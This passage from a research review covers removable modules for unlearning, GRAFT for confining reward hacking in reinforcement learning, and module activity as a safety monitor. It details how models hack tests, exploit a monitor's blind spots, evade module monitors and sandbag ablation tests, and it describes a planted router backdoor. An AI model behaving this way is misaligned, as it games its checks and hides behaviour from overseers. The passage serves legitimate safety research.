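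The half of the labels that was hidden was also chosen at random, so every kind of virology text still had labelled examples. A real classifier is more likely to miss a whole type of document, such as papers in another language or discussions in slang. In the toy network, a third feature that never appears with a label would have the same gradient in the core and the module, so each would learn half of it. That is still better than filtering, which would leave all of it in the core, but half the ability would remain after ablation. How well absorption works in such cases depends on how much the missed text has in common with the labelled text. Roland and colleagues list label errors of this kind as an open question.

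### Filtering and adapters as rivals

Bad labels may also harm filtering less than these comparisons suggest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters by filtering single tokens instead of whole documents, so a history article with a medical aside loses only the aside. When medical tokens were replaced with a placeholder, the largest model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole documents filtered, the fraction was about 1/30. They found that a poor classifier can still work well if it errs towards removing too much and the developer has enough compute to make up for the lost text.

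The 1/7,000 figure isn't directly comparable with GRAM's, which concern different subjects and data, but it suggests that Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with a fairly mild form of filtering. They labeled whole datasets, so any virology on the general web pages counted as general text for both GRAM and the filtered models. Cloud and colleagues had already routed single tokens, so a developer could in principle combine fine-grained labels with modules.

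Rathi and Radford also showed that their filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, and generalised from refusal training better than an unfiltered model. There is no such result for GRAM. Roland and colleagues do not know whether instruction tuning, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, would preserve or erode the separation.

FT-LoRA is a more serious alternative to GRAM. Its core never trains on labelled sensitive text, so if the labels are complete, removing the adapters is as reliable as filtering the training data, and the adapters add little compute. On stories, FT-LoRA removed more of the target capability than GRAM but did worse on general text, and on realistic data the two performed about equally. Roland and colleagues also built GRAM out of adapters and the fine-tuned version out of small feed-forward modules, at 100 million parameters, and found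 that the results depended mainly on the training method, not the type of module. They add that a single pass over a small amount of sensitive text favours adapters, which may lack the capacity to learn a large subject. FT-LoRA seems the simpler choice for a developer with good labels and one subject per customer, and GRAM the better one when labels are patchy or customers need several subjects at once.

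Both outperform modules without a shared core. DEMix, an earlier design, gives each subject its own expert of equal size. It scored 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on retained topics, because each expert had to learn basic language from its own small share of the text.

Ghosal and colleagues take sharing further with a 1-billion-parameter model that treats each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a separate source. Every layer has 500 shared feed-forward neurons and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article activates 100 neurons from the pool, chosen by a random number generator seeded with the article's title. The method does not block gradients to the shared neurons, so separation comes only from the interference described above. Switching off an article's neurons removed most facts found only in that article and kept facts that also appeared elsewhere, much like retraining without the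 article.

Ghosal and colleagues object that gradient routing needs a dedicated set of neurons for each source and prevents the model from learning jointly across sources. The second objection applies more to SGTM, which uses strict masks, than to GRAM, whose core learns from some of the sensitive batches. Ghosal and colleagues' own design suits a publisher who wants one article removed, but it is less suited to removing a dangerous subject because it is meant to keep whatever many articles have in common.

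### Abilities that don't live in a module

Their results also show that no form of routing can remove facts a model can work out from other sources. Some facts found in only one article survived when its neurons were off, and a model retrained without the article could also predict most of these. In the same way, a model may assemble a dangerous ability from unlabeled material on general biology, chemistry and laboratory practice. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing can isolate a narrower part of such an ability than filtering can, but they accept that removing it may unavoidably harm overlapping abilities. Anthropic says the same of filtering and GRAM, and adds that some dangerous knowledge may be impossible to separate from general knowledge by any method.

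An ability can also survive in the shared parameters after its module is removed. In GRAM, every module works on hidden states produced by the core's attention layers and embeddings, and half the sensitive batches in the realistic experiments trained those parts directly. A comment on *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* raises the worry that gradients passing back through the designated neurons will teach the same material to earlier shared layers. SGTM prevents this on labelled text by masking the whole core, but not on unlabelled text, which updates all parameters. The gradient routing post also warns that if a module is too small, the model would have to store what doesn't fit somewhere else.

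A group that obtained the weights could fine-tune on far more than half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect that this would partly recover the missing capability, even in filtered models. Shilov and colleagues' attack used up to 92 million tokens of biology and restored the lost performance. If the developer releases the modules along with the core, the attacker can simply switch them on.

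An attacker can also paste the missing material into the prompt instead of training on it. In the comments on the forum version of Roland and colleagues' announcement, a reader asked whether removal would still matter once models could learn continually or rederive what they lack. The reply was that a developer who runs the model on its own servers can monitor prompts for such material, and that forcing the model to read millions of tokens first at least makes the ability more expensive to use. Neither point helps much with a capable model whose weights are public.

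All the GRAM results measure next-token prediction, and none of the models was large enough to pose a real danger. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. One extension of the approach treats a module's activity as a sign that the model is using an ability. Another, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), confines behaviour that a model picks up during reinforcement learning.

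## Confining flagged behaviour to removable parameters in reinforcement learning

GRAM and SGTM rely on text labelled by subject. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples by attempting tasks, and a reward function scores each attempt. If the function has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. A common remedy is to check the attempts with a monitor, such as a keyword search or another language model, and subtract a penalty from the reward for each attempt it flags.

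Suppose a hack earns extra reward $g$, the monitor catches it with probability $q$, and the penalty is $p$. On average the hack still pays if

$$g > qp.$$

If the monitor never catches a kind of hack, $q$ is zero for that hack, so no penalty is large enough. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues from incentives of this kind that further training can make a model less safe by making it better at evading the monitor.

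The pattern of a monitor's mistakes may matter more than their number. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used realistic monitors to penalise reward hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model, but most runs still ended in hacking. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes did as well or better, even when less accurate, because random mistakes give the model no pattern to exploit.

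### Why a penalty selects "indeed"

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* proposes a method called GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning) for monitors with such blind spots. One of its test environments asks simple questions about objects. A correct answer earns 1.0, and on questions about colour the flawed reward function adds 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite", up to 0.3. The monitor catches every word except "indeed". With the penalty of 10 used in this environment, the rewards are:

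| Answer to "What color is a banana?" | Reward | Flagged | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | no | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | yes | −8.9 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | no | 1.1 |
| A banana is indeed actually yellow. | 1.2 | yes | −8.8 |

The penalty soon eliminates "actually", leaving only attempts that score 1.0 or 1.1. The training algorithm compares attempts at the same question by subtracting their average reward and dividing by their spread, so this gap of 0.1 pushes the model as hard as a gap of 10 would. The penalised model learned to say "indeed" consistently, and a larger penalty would have changed nothing because "indeed" never incurs it.

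### The gridworld experiment

The alternative is to leave the reward alone and use the monitor to choose which parameters an attempt updates. Cloud and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a network of about 273,000 parameters that moved an agent around a 5×5 grid. They wanted the agent to reach a diamond on the grid and avoid a ghost. In each episode, the diamond's square and the ghost's square each had a fixed probability of being under oversight, and the agent could see whether each one was. If the agent reached one of these squares without oversight, the reward did not depend on whether the square held the diamond or the ghost.

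An agent penalised for reaching ghosts under oversight learned to avoid them, but it still walked to unsupervised ghosts when they were closer than the diamond. For the routed agent, Cloud and colleagues rewarded reaching the ghost and the diamond equally and gave the network two expert modules, with a gate that mixed their outputs. When the agent reached either square under oversight, of the two experts, they updated only the one for that square, and the gate learned to favour it. In other episodes, they updated the whole network. After training, they fixed the gate so that only the diamond expert was active.

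This agent did about as well with 5% oversight as the alternatives did with 30%. It still walked over a ghost that lay on the shortest path to the diamond, because the diamond expert had not been trained to go around it. Without the gate, the experts tended to lose their specialisation during training.

### How GRAFT works

GRAFT applies the same idea to a finished language model. It freezes the model and adds two adapters of equal size, called *retain* and *forget*. Each adapter adds a small feed-forward branch to every layer. Together, the adapters add about 0.7% to the parameter count of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

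1. The model attempts the tasks with both adapters on, and the ordinary reward function scores the attempts.
2. An attempt that the monitor doesn't flag updates both adapters.
3. A flagged attempt updates only the forget adapter, with its gradient doubled.
4. Alongside this, the model trains with only the retain adapter on, usually on separate "anchor" tasks that offer no hacks.
5. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

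Doubling the strength of updates from flagged attempts keeps the monitor from acting as a hidden penalty. If flagged attempts updated one adapter at normal strength, the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, which would again favour unflagged hacks. GRAFT also leaves flagged attempts out of the average reward it subtracts from each score. These attempts tend to score highly, so including them would make most of the retain adapter's examples look worse than average.

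### Countdown with a test the model can edit

The main experiment uses an environment from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) in which the model solves an arithmetic puzzle. The model must write an expression that uses each given number once and equals a target. For example, given 44, 19 and 35 and the target 98, it could write 44 + 19 + 35. It returns two files, one with the solution and one with the test that checks it, and gets full reward if its solution passes its own version of the test.

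The model can hack the task in three main ways. It can replace the test with one that always passes, delete the rule that each number must appear exactly once, or change the puzzle to an easier one. The GRAFT experiments used a monitor that catches every hack of the first kind and none of the others. Qwen3-8B was first fine-tuned on solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which were hacks, so that it would try hacking during reinforcement learning.

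| Training | Attempts that hack |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| No intervention | most |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | about 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.6% |

The penalised model never replaced the test. It instead deleted the rule about using each number once, a change the monitor could not detect, so a developer relying on that monitor would have concluded that the model had stopped hacking. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on, and removing the forget adapter eliminated almost all hacking.

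GRAFT's developers measured honest ability on a version of the puzzle with no files to tamper with. They reported a gain of roughly 16 percentage points over the starting model, although their detailed results show a gain of 19, from 60.2% to 79.2%. The unrouted adapters gained about as much, so routing removed the hacks with little or no loss in arithmetic ability.

The penalty fails because of the monitor's blind spot. Khalifa and colleagues penalised hacks in the same environment using a detector that caught any tampering with the files. Hacking in a 7-billion-parameter model fell below 20%, and honest solving kept improving. Deleting the hacks from the fine-tuning data beforehand kept hacking near zero throughout. A developer who can detect all such tampering or filter the data this way has little need for GRAFT.

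Inoculation prompting is a simpler method that tells the model to hack during training and removes the instruction afterwards. It matched GRAFT on both hacking and honest solving when only half the puzzles allowed hacking. When every puzzle allowed it, models trained with inoculation prompting hacked more and solved fewer puzzles than those trained with GRAFT.

### Six small environments

The banana questions are one of six environments for SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. The others involve repeating a phrase, adding, sorting, naming a city's country, and answering in different personas. In each environment, half the prompts allow hacks, and the monitor misses some kinds of hack. Models trained by penalising or discarding flagged attempts hacked almost exclusively in the ways the monitor misses. GRAFT produced the least hacking of any method tested. The model it trained scored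 higher on the tasks than the original model, but often lower than the penalised model.

Models trained with GRAFT also hacked less than those trained with the penalty when the monitor flagged only a random half, quarter or tenth of the hacks it could detect. But GRAFT's success depended on which hacks the monitor could detect. In the addition environment, the same four words earn extra reward, and the monitor normally catches only "indeed". When the developers changed the monitor to catch the other three words and miss "indeed", the GRAFT model hacked about 60% of the time, even though the same monitor worked for the banana questions.

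The developers' explanation is that GRAFT needs a substantial share of the hacks to be detectable. They chose environments in which ordinary training would end with frequent detectable hacks, so the main results come from favourable cases.

### Coding tasks with a larger model

The largest experiment used ordinary fine-tuning to train Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at multi-step coding tasks. Half the attempts were hacks. A random fifth of the hacks were labelled and updated only the forget adapter, while the rest were mixed in with the honest attempts. The developers then tested the model on 99 new tasks.

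When prompted to look for a way around the task's checks, the GRAFT model never hacked. The original model and a model fine-tuned only on honest attempts each hacked about 30% of the time, and a model with adapters but no routing hacked about 80% of the time. The GRAFT model also solved as many tasks correctly as the model fine-tuned on honest attempts.

The base model is frozen and the forget adapter has been removed, so only the retain adapter can have made this model less likely to hack than the original. It apparently learned to suppress hacking, rather than merely not learning to hack, perhaps to offset the forget adapter during training. This isn't entirely desirable, because a model that won't hack when its user asks it to test the checks is ignoring instructions.

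The experiment is much less informative without that prompt. With nearly every method, the model hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the unrouted adapters solved more tasks than GRAFT did. Each method had only one training run.

### Why unflagged hacks might follow

GRAFT's central claim is that deleting the forget adapter also removes hacks that the monitor never caught. The routing rule doesn't guarantee this. If the first three banana answers form one group, GRAFT averages the two unflagged rewards, 1.0 and 1.1, to get 1.05. The answer with "indeed" scores above that average and the plain answer scores below it, and both update the retain adapter. Routing alone would therefore still train the retain adapter to produce "indeed".

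*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* suggests three reasons why this might not happen:

- **The model may never try the unflagged hack.** If replacing the test already earns full reward, deleting a rule from it gains nothing. This fits the Countdown results, where the other hacks never became common. It can't explain the fine-tuning results, because those attempts were fixed in advance, or the small environments where the model kept using unflagged hacks throughout.
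- **The unflagged hack may produce smaller updates.** In fine-tuning, the push towards a choice is proportional to $1-P$, where $P$ is the probability the model already gives it. If the forget adapter has raised that probability from 5% to 80%, the push on both adapters falls from 0.95 to 0.2.
- **The forget adapter may absorb the update**, as removable modules seem to do with unlabelled text.

The second reason, smaller updates, should also apply to an inoculation adapter, which is trained on the labelled hacks first and then frozen. *Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* reports that these adapters suppress unwanted traits better than prompts do. GRAFT did better than an inoculation adapter in the 32-billion-parameter experiment, which suggests that smaller updates aren't the whole explanation. The evidence for absorption is also weak. Shilov and colleagues found that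 text on the removed subject mainly updated the removable parameters, but GRAFT's developers didn't see such a clear separation in exploratory tests on small environments.

The result in the banana environment has a simpler explanation. An answer containing both "indeed" and "actually" earns a reward of 1.2, and the monitor flags it because of "actually". The forget adapter can then learn "indeed" directly from flagged answers. Where this happens, the test is easier than it looks, because the supposedly undetectable hack keeps appearing in answers that the monitor flags. In practice, a monitor might miss hacks that never occur alongside detectable ones.

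How far the forget adapter generalises seems to depend on the setting. After Countdown training, the model with both adapters on also hacked 40% of the time on a set of programming problems, mostly by writing the expected answers into its code, a method it could not have learned from the puzzles. The starting model hacked 11.5% of the time, and the trained model hacked 9.9% of the time after the forget adapter was deleted. But in four of five variants with less familiar prompts, the forget adapter barely changed the hacking rate, and deleting it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

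The design of the adapters also matters. Low-rank adapters separated the behaviours less well, probably because both adapters add their corrections to the same matrix. If each correction could be any matrix, the two adapters would receive identical gradients from every unflagged attempt and learn the same thing. Roland and colleagues had found that the type of module made little difference, but their modules learned from text sorted by subject.

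### What the anchor tasks contribute

In Cloud and colleagues' terms, GRAFT removes a disposition but leaves the capability in place. The finished model can still edit a test file but is less likely to. Cloud and colleagues warn that after a module responsible for a disposition is deleted, the rest of the network must handle situations it never had to handle alone. Further training to repair the damage could bring the disposition back.

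Anchor training addresses this by training the retain adapter on its own. It was unnecessary in Countdown, where the anchor was a set of ordinary programming problems. Without it, the model solved 77.8% of puzzles and hacked on 0.4%. Training on the anchor alone improved puzzle-solving only slightly, so it can't account for GRAFT's gain.

In the small environments, by contrast, task performance without anchor training fell almost to zero in two cases and below the original model's in a third. The developers had trouble finding suitable hack-free tasks for such a weak model, so they used the same environment as the anchor and penalised flagged attempts there. A fifth of all attempts trained the retain adapter this way, so the monitor did affect the reward in these experiments, though far less often than in ordinary penalised training. When the developers used the unhackable prompts as the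 anchor instead, hacking fell to zero without a penalty, but they couldn't rule out that the gains on the task came from the anchor itself.

### The distance to frontier training

The summary *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments as limited to small models and simple monitors. All the reinforcement learning involved single responses from models of at most 8 billion parameters. The monitors were fixed rules, whereas in practice they would probably be language models. The researchers also chose settings in which penalties fail and did not measure how common such settings are.

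A long task could offer an AI agent hundreds of hacks that earn different amounts of reward. If an undetected hack earns more than any detected one, the model can increase its reward by finding it, and GRAFT rewards it in full. GRAFT also fails if hacking replaces honest attempts. In a harder version of the sorting task, the model attempted the hack on every prompt, which left no correct answers to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better there because it made honest attempts worthwhile again.

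GRAFT also lets the model go on hacking throughout training. This is harmless in an arithmetic puzzle but could do damage if the model has access to outside systems. The developers suggest using some monitors for penalties and others for routing, so a lab could penalise the most dangerous behaviour and route the rest. The model could still learn any forms of the penalised behaviour that the penalty monitors miss, which is the original problem.

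## Using module activity as a monitoring signal

GRAM and SGTM put an ability in a module that a developer can delete. The developer could instead keep the module and record when it is active. If nearly all of a model's virology knowledge sits in one module, that record shows when the model is drawing on that knowledge, whatever it writes in its chain of thought. Keeping this record takes almost no extra computation when a router already decides which modules run for each token.

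Module activity can serve as a monitoring signal only if the module runs whenever the model uses the corresponding ability and is mostly idle otherwise. Deleting the module doesn't test either condition. A GRAM module that is switched on runs for every token, so a monitor would have to measure how much the module adds to the residual stream. Most of the evidence therefore comes from ordinary mixture-of-experts models, in which routers pick experts for each token but developers never assigned subjects to the experts.

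### RouteScan

Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RouteScan*, tried to detect harmful requests from expert use alone. Their detector never sees the prompt, the answer or the hidden states. It sees only how many threads (parallel strands of computation) the graphics processor runs for each expert while the model reads the prompt. The more tokens an expert receives, the more threads it needs. If $n_{l,e}$ is the count for expert $e$ in layer $l$, the program computes that expert's share of the layer's work,

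$$p_{l,e}=\frac{n_{l,e}}{\sum_{e'} n_{l,e'}},$$

and adds four numbers per layer that describe how evenly the work is spread. It then keeps the features that separate harmful from harmless prompts consistently across datasets, and combines them in a weighted sum.

Lv and colleagues tested the detector on four open models with about 7 to 20 billion parameters. They trained it on several collections of harmful prompts and tested it on another. The harmless prompts were the same sentences with the dangerous words replaced by safe ones. The AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, ranged from 0.919 to 0.9985.

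The paper doesn't state false-alarm rates, but its accuracy and F1 scores determine them if each test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with about 16 billion parameters, on one type of processor, they come to:

| Unseen collection | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.998 | 91% | 0.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.976 | 83% | 3.8% |
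| CatHarmfulQA | 0.980 | 87% | 4.2% |
| HarmBench | 0.987 | 100% | 22.5% |

The detector ranks prompts nearly as well on HarmBench as on AdvBench, but it raises about a hundred times as many false alarms on HarmBench. The alarm threshold was set on the training collections and didn't suit HarmBench. An operator would have to recalibrate it on real traffic, where harmless requests are far more varied than edited copies of harmful ones.

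Because each pair of prompts differs mainly in its dangerous words, the detector may be responding to vocabulary more than to purpose. Lv and colleagues don't compare it with a text classifier, which would be the natural way to check. They also tested disguised requests on two of the models, and AUROC was at least 0.954 for two kinds of disguise absent from training. But the harmless prompts in that test weren't disguised, so the detector could have identified the harmful ones by their disguise alone. Nobody in these experiments was trying to fool the detector, and it is meant to detect harmful requests from users, not plans that the model forms itself.

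RouteScan also monitors only which experts the model uses while reading the prompt. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) found that expert use at this stage doesn't predict expert use while the model writes its answer. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, one of RouteScan's four models, a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon activated nearly identical experts until the model began to answer. A monitor for the model's own behaviour would have to track expert use throughout the answer.

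### What experts specialise in

If each expert handled one subject, a person could tell a text's subject from the routing record. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), an early study of a large open model, found little sign of this. The model, which has 47 billion parameters and eight experts per layer, used the experts in very similar proportions for biology abstracts, philosophy papers and physics-style papers in LaTeX. Its routing did follow surface form, such as the indentation in code or the word "self" in Python.

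Mixtral may be an extreme case of experts specialising little. Wang and colleagues suspect that its experts began as copies of a single network, which would explain this. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) studied 12 dense and mixture-of-experts models and describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. It also found that single neurons were easier to interpret in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts at a time. In the model built for *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), 86% of the experts handling the word "bank" differed between texts about rivers and texts about finance, so its routing depended on meaning.

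But an expert's narrow jobs may be unrelated to each other. For each expert in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) identified the 20 features of the hidden state that best predicted when the router would choose it. Grouped by meaning, each expert's features formed 11.3 clusters on average, compared with one for a subject specialist and about 17 for random assignment. Part of the reason may be load balancing, a training term that rewards the router for using all experts equally. If a batch of text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts to keep their use equal.

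One expert being active is weak evidence of the subject. RouteScan can still work because it combines hundreds of expert counts, just as a classifier can detect a concept from many neurons that each respond to several concepts. This makes RouteScan a trained classifier with a classifier's weaknesses, and it loses the main attraction of a module with a known function.

Occasionally one expert does matter a lot. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* describes a behaviour that researchers planted in OLMoE-1B-7B by training only the router. A trigger in the prompt set it off 99.8% of the time. Masking the expert that the trigger favoured cut this to about 23%, and most of the effect came from a single expert in layer 2. However, the behaviour was artificial and its trigger was known. For ordinary harmful prompts, *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral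 MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) found only subtle differences in routing, spread over many experts.

### Monet's experts for single concepts

One remedy is to use so many experts that each can handle a single concept. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) gives every layer 262,144 experts. Storing that many networks would take far too much memory, so each layer stores 512 versions of one half of an expert and 512 of the other, and forms each expert by combining one half from each set ($512 \times 512 = 262{,}144$).

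Many of the resulting experts have recognisable subjects, such as chemical compounds or US states. The letters "Bay" activate one expert in "Bay Area" and a different one in "Bayesian". Park and colleagues also deleted experts by subject. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on code, deleting the Python experts lowered the share of Python problems solved within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points. The average for five other programming languages fell by 1.1 points. They found no subject experts in OLMoE using the same criterion.

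At about 4 billion parameters, Monet scored slightly lower than a dense model trained on the same amount of text, averaging 51.1% on eight benchmarks against 52.0%. But training determines which concepts the experts specialize in, so someone would still have to find the experts that matter for oversight. Park and colleagues tested deletion but did not try to detect anything from the experts' activity.

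### An alert for two kinds of activity at once

In *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, Watts and Sokol (2026) propose deciding in advance what the modules are for. They want a signal that doesn't depend on written reasoning, because GPT-6 Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing its reasoning down. The paper reports no experiments.

In this design, text first passes through a general module called the "commander". A router then sends each token to a generalist module or to one or more specialist modules, each several layers deep, for subjects such as virology or cyberattacks. A final set of shared layers turns the result into output. Strategic reasoning is harder to separate from general thought, so it stays in the commander, where labelled experts handle long-term planning, deception, avoiding detection and working out what other people know.

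The monitor raises an alert when the modules for dangerous subject knowledge and strategic reasoning are both unusually active during a task. A biology student's questions should activate only the virology module, and a negotiation game should activate only the strategy experts. Watts and Sokol expect the combination to be rare in harmless use and hard for a dangerous model to avoid. The software could respond by disabling the specialist module, blocking tools or running a monitor that uses more compute.

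During training, data labels would force text through the matching modules, while gradient routing or frozen weights would stop other parts of the model from learning it. Watts and Sokol exempt the dangerous experts from ordinary load balancing, which addresses the problem Lasy and colleagues describe. They may also leave routing unconstrained in the earliest and latest layers, where experts tend to process syntax.

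They propose five tests:

| Question | Set-up | Result that would support the design |
|---|---|---|
| Does module activity reveal an ability in use when the model writes no reasoning? | Small modular transformer, synthetic tasks | The monitor catches clearly more than one that reads only the output, with tolerable false alarms |
| Is the ability really in the module? | Ablate the module | The specialist skill declines and other skills survive |
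| What is the capability cost? | Compare with a standard mixture-of-experts model of similar compute | A small gap, ideally under 10% |
| Does the separation survive pressure to avoid the module? | Fine-tune with a penalty for using the labelled expert | The skill gets worse instead of moving elsewhere |
| Can a developer convert an existing model cheaply? | Add one trained expert to a small open model | The earlier results hold again |

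GRAM and SGTM partly answer the second question. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) addresses the fifth by moving hazardous knowledge of biology and cyberattacks into removable experts in existing models, although its goal is control rather than detection.

Watts and Sokol would abandon a version of the design if, in toy models, its routing didn't help detect the chosen abilities and deleting the modules didn't weaken those abilities. If both failures occurred even with all shared weights frozen while the specialist modules trained, they would doubt the whole idea. They might also reconsider if the loss of capability stayed very large in versions designed to reduce it. They are less willing to count a moderately large loss against the design because they expect AI companies to reduce it, and they admit that this expectation is hard to falsify.

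None of the five tests covers the paper's most original claim, that dangerous knowledge and strategic reasoning rarely occur together in harmless work. Testing that claim would require a record of ordinary use, and there are reasons to doubt it, because some harmless work combines the two. A security consultant planning a simulated attack has to think about what the defenders will notice, and an epidemiologist preparing for bioterrorism has to work out what an attacker would do.

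### How many alerts would be real

The rarity of the combination matters because serious misuse is itself rare. If a fraction $b$ of requests are dangerous, and the monitor flags a fraction $d$ of those and a fraction $f$ of harmless ones, the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{d\,b}{d\,b+f\,(1-b)}.$$

Suppose 100 out of 10 million requests are dangerous. The rates in this example are invented for illustration. An alert on the subject module alone catches 90% of the dangerous requests and flags 1% of the harmless ones. The strategy experts are also active in 90% of the dangerous requests that this alert catches.

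| Alert | Dangerous requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject module alone | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Both, if strategy is active in 5% of the flagged harmless requests | 81 | about 5,000 | 1.6% |
| Both, if strategy is active in 30% of them | 81 | about 30,000 | 0.3% |

Requiring both signals helps, but even in the better case more than 98% of alerts are false. For half the alerts to be real, a monitor that catches 90% of dangerous requests would have to flag no more than about one in 110,000 harmless requests. RouteScan's best result in the table above was about one in 500.

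Long tasks are more likely to cause false alarms if a single token can trigger the alert. If each harmless token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering it, a harmless task of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance of an alert. A threshold on activity over the whole task, which is closer to what Watts and Sokol suggest, would avoid many of these false alarms.

With these numbers, automatically shutting down flagged tasks would mostly interrupt legitimate users. The signal would work better as a first filter. The subject alert cuts 10 million requests to about 100,000 and keeps 90 of the 100 dangerous ones, so a monitor that needs more compute per request has to check only 1% of the traffic.

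### Ways around the module

An ability that has leaked into the shared parts of a model can operate without activating the module. GRAM's core, for instance, still learned part of the sensitive subjects when half the training labels were missing. Watts and Sokol reply that a model will tend to use the module anyway, because the module works better. That is plausible for tasks that need the model's full ability, but a task that needs only basic virology might use only the leaked part.

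The model can also use a module's output after the module has stopped running. If the virology module runs while the model reads a paper, attention can carry the module's output to tokens written much later. The strategy experts might then use that output while the virology module is idle. A monitor that looks for both kinds of activity at the same token would miss this, which is another reason to watch the whole task.

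A harmful plan may not need a dangerous module. Watts and Sokol give the example of combining general chemistry with planning skills. But they argue that a model could hardly become good at a virology task without reasoning about virology in a way that activates the virology module. This argument is strongest for subjects with their own body of knowledge. It is much weaker for fraud or quietly sabotaging software, which rely on the same writing and programming skills as honest work.

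Reinforcement learning can move abilities after pretraining has separated them, because it strengthens whichever parameters contribute to success. Watts and Sokol would label each task by the abilities it needs and freeze or restrict the other modules. But a task's label may not cover the abilities the model actually uses to solve it. If a model solves an ordinary programming task by discovering a way to break into the test system, the update trains its general programming parts in hacking. Periodic ablation tests might reveal that abilities have moved, but Watts and Sokol warn that a model could deliberately underperform on these tests, and they would rather prevent the movement than rely on detecting it.

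Concentrating safety behaviour in a few experts can make it easier to remove, so they would keep refusal training spread across the model.

They also insist that developers never penalise a model for what the monitor detects. As with penalties for reward hacking, the model could learn to evade the monitor, in this case by doing a suspicious task without the virology module. Developers can still penalise routing that doesn't match a task's label during training, because that pushes the ability into its module rather than out of it. The rule is hard to follow in practice, because releasing the version of a model that raises the fewest alerts can have the same effect as a penalty. In their fourth test, they deliberately break the rule to measure the worst-case damage.

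## How much a model can compute between readable tokens

Watts and Sokol designed their module monitor for models that can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down. An ordinary transformer can do only a limited amount, since reasoning too long for its stack of layers has to pass through text. Researchers at Google DeepMind and at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, have tried to quantify this limit.

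### Why long calculations have to surface

Suppose a model has to square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by some large number $n$, and repeat this on each new remainder until it has done a thousand squarings. Each squaring needs the previous result, and nobody knows a real shortcut without knowing the factors of $n$. Even on the generous assumption that a transformer can do one squaring per layer, a 60-layer model only gets to the 60th remainder by its top layer. More token positions don't help, because hidden states never carry information from a higher layer to a lower one. If the model writes the remainder down, the bottom layer can read it and the next 60 squarings can start. The model therefore has to write at least 16 intermediate results to reach the thousandth remainder.

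Summing a thousand numbers takes many additions, but a network can finish in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on. The limit applies to the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before, not to the total amount of work.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite results in complexity theory about which problems have such long chains. Under widely believed conjectures, ordinary computers can efficiently solve some problems that no shallow circuit can solve, including planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of acting step by step under uncertainty. These results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't establish how complicated a plan a particular 60-layer model can make before it has to write something.

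### Counting the steps

Layers are an awkward unit, since it isn't clear whether a normalisation step is a layer of its own, or whether an attention layer should count for more than a simple matrix multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break the network down into a circuit of elementary operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The depth of the network is

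$$\mathrm{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\;\max_{P \text{ in } C}\;\mathrm{length}(P),$$

where $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function $f$, and $P$ is any path through it from input to output. Without the size limit, a gigantic lookup table could stand in for any network and make it look shallow. To get *opaque* serial depth, one marks the nodes that people can read and takes the greatest depth between them. When every token counts as readable, that is the depth of the computation behind a single token.

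A small network shows how the counting works. It has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

| Part | Operations that must follow one another | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | multiply by a weight, apply ReLU | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second hidden layer | multiply, add four numbers in two rounds, apply ReLU | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | multiply, add four numbers in two rounds | 1 + 2 = 3 |

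The depth is at most 9. With 4,096 neurons in each hidden layer, it would be only 29, because adding 4,096 numbers takes 12 rounds.

Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, has 62 layers. In 52 of them attention covers a short window, and each adds 185 steps. In the other ten it covers all $T$ tokens of the text, and each adds $165 + 2\log_2 T$. The operations before the first layer and after the last add another 52:

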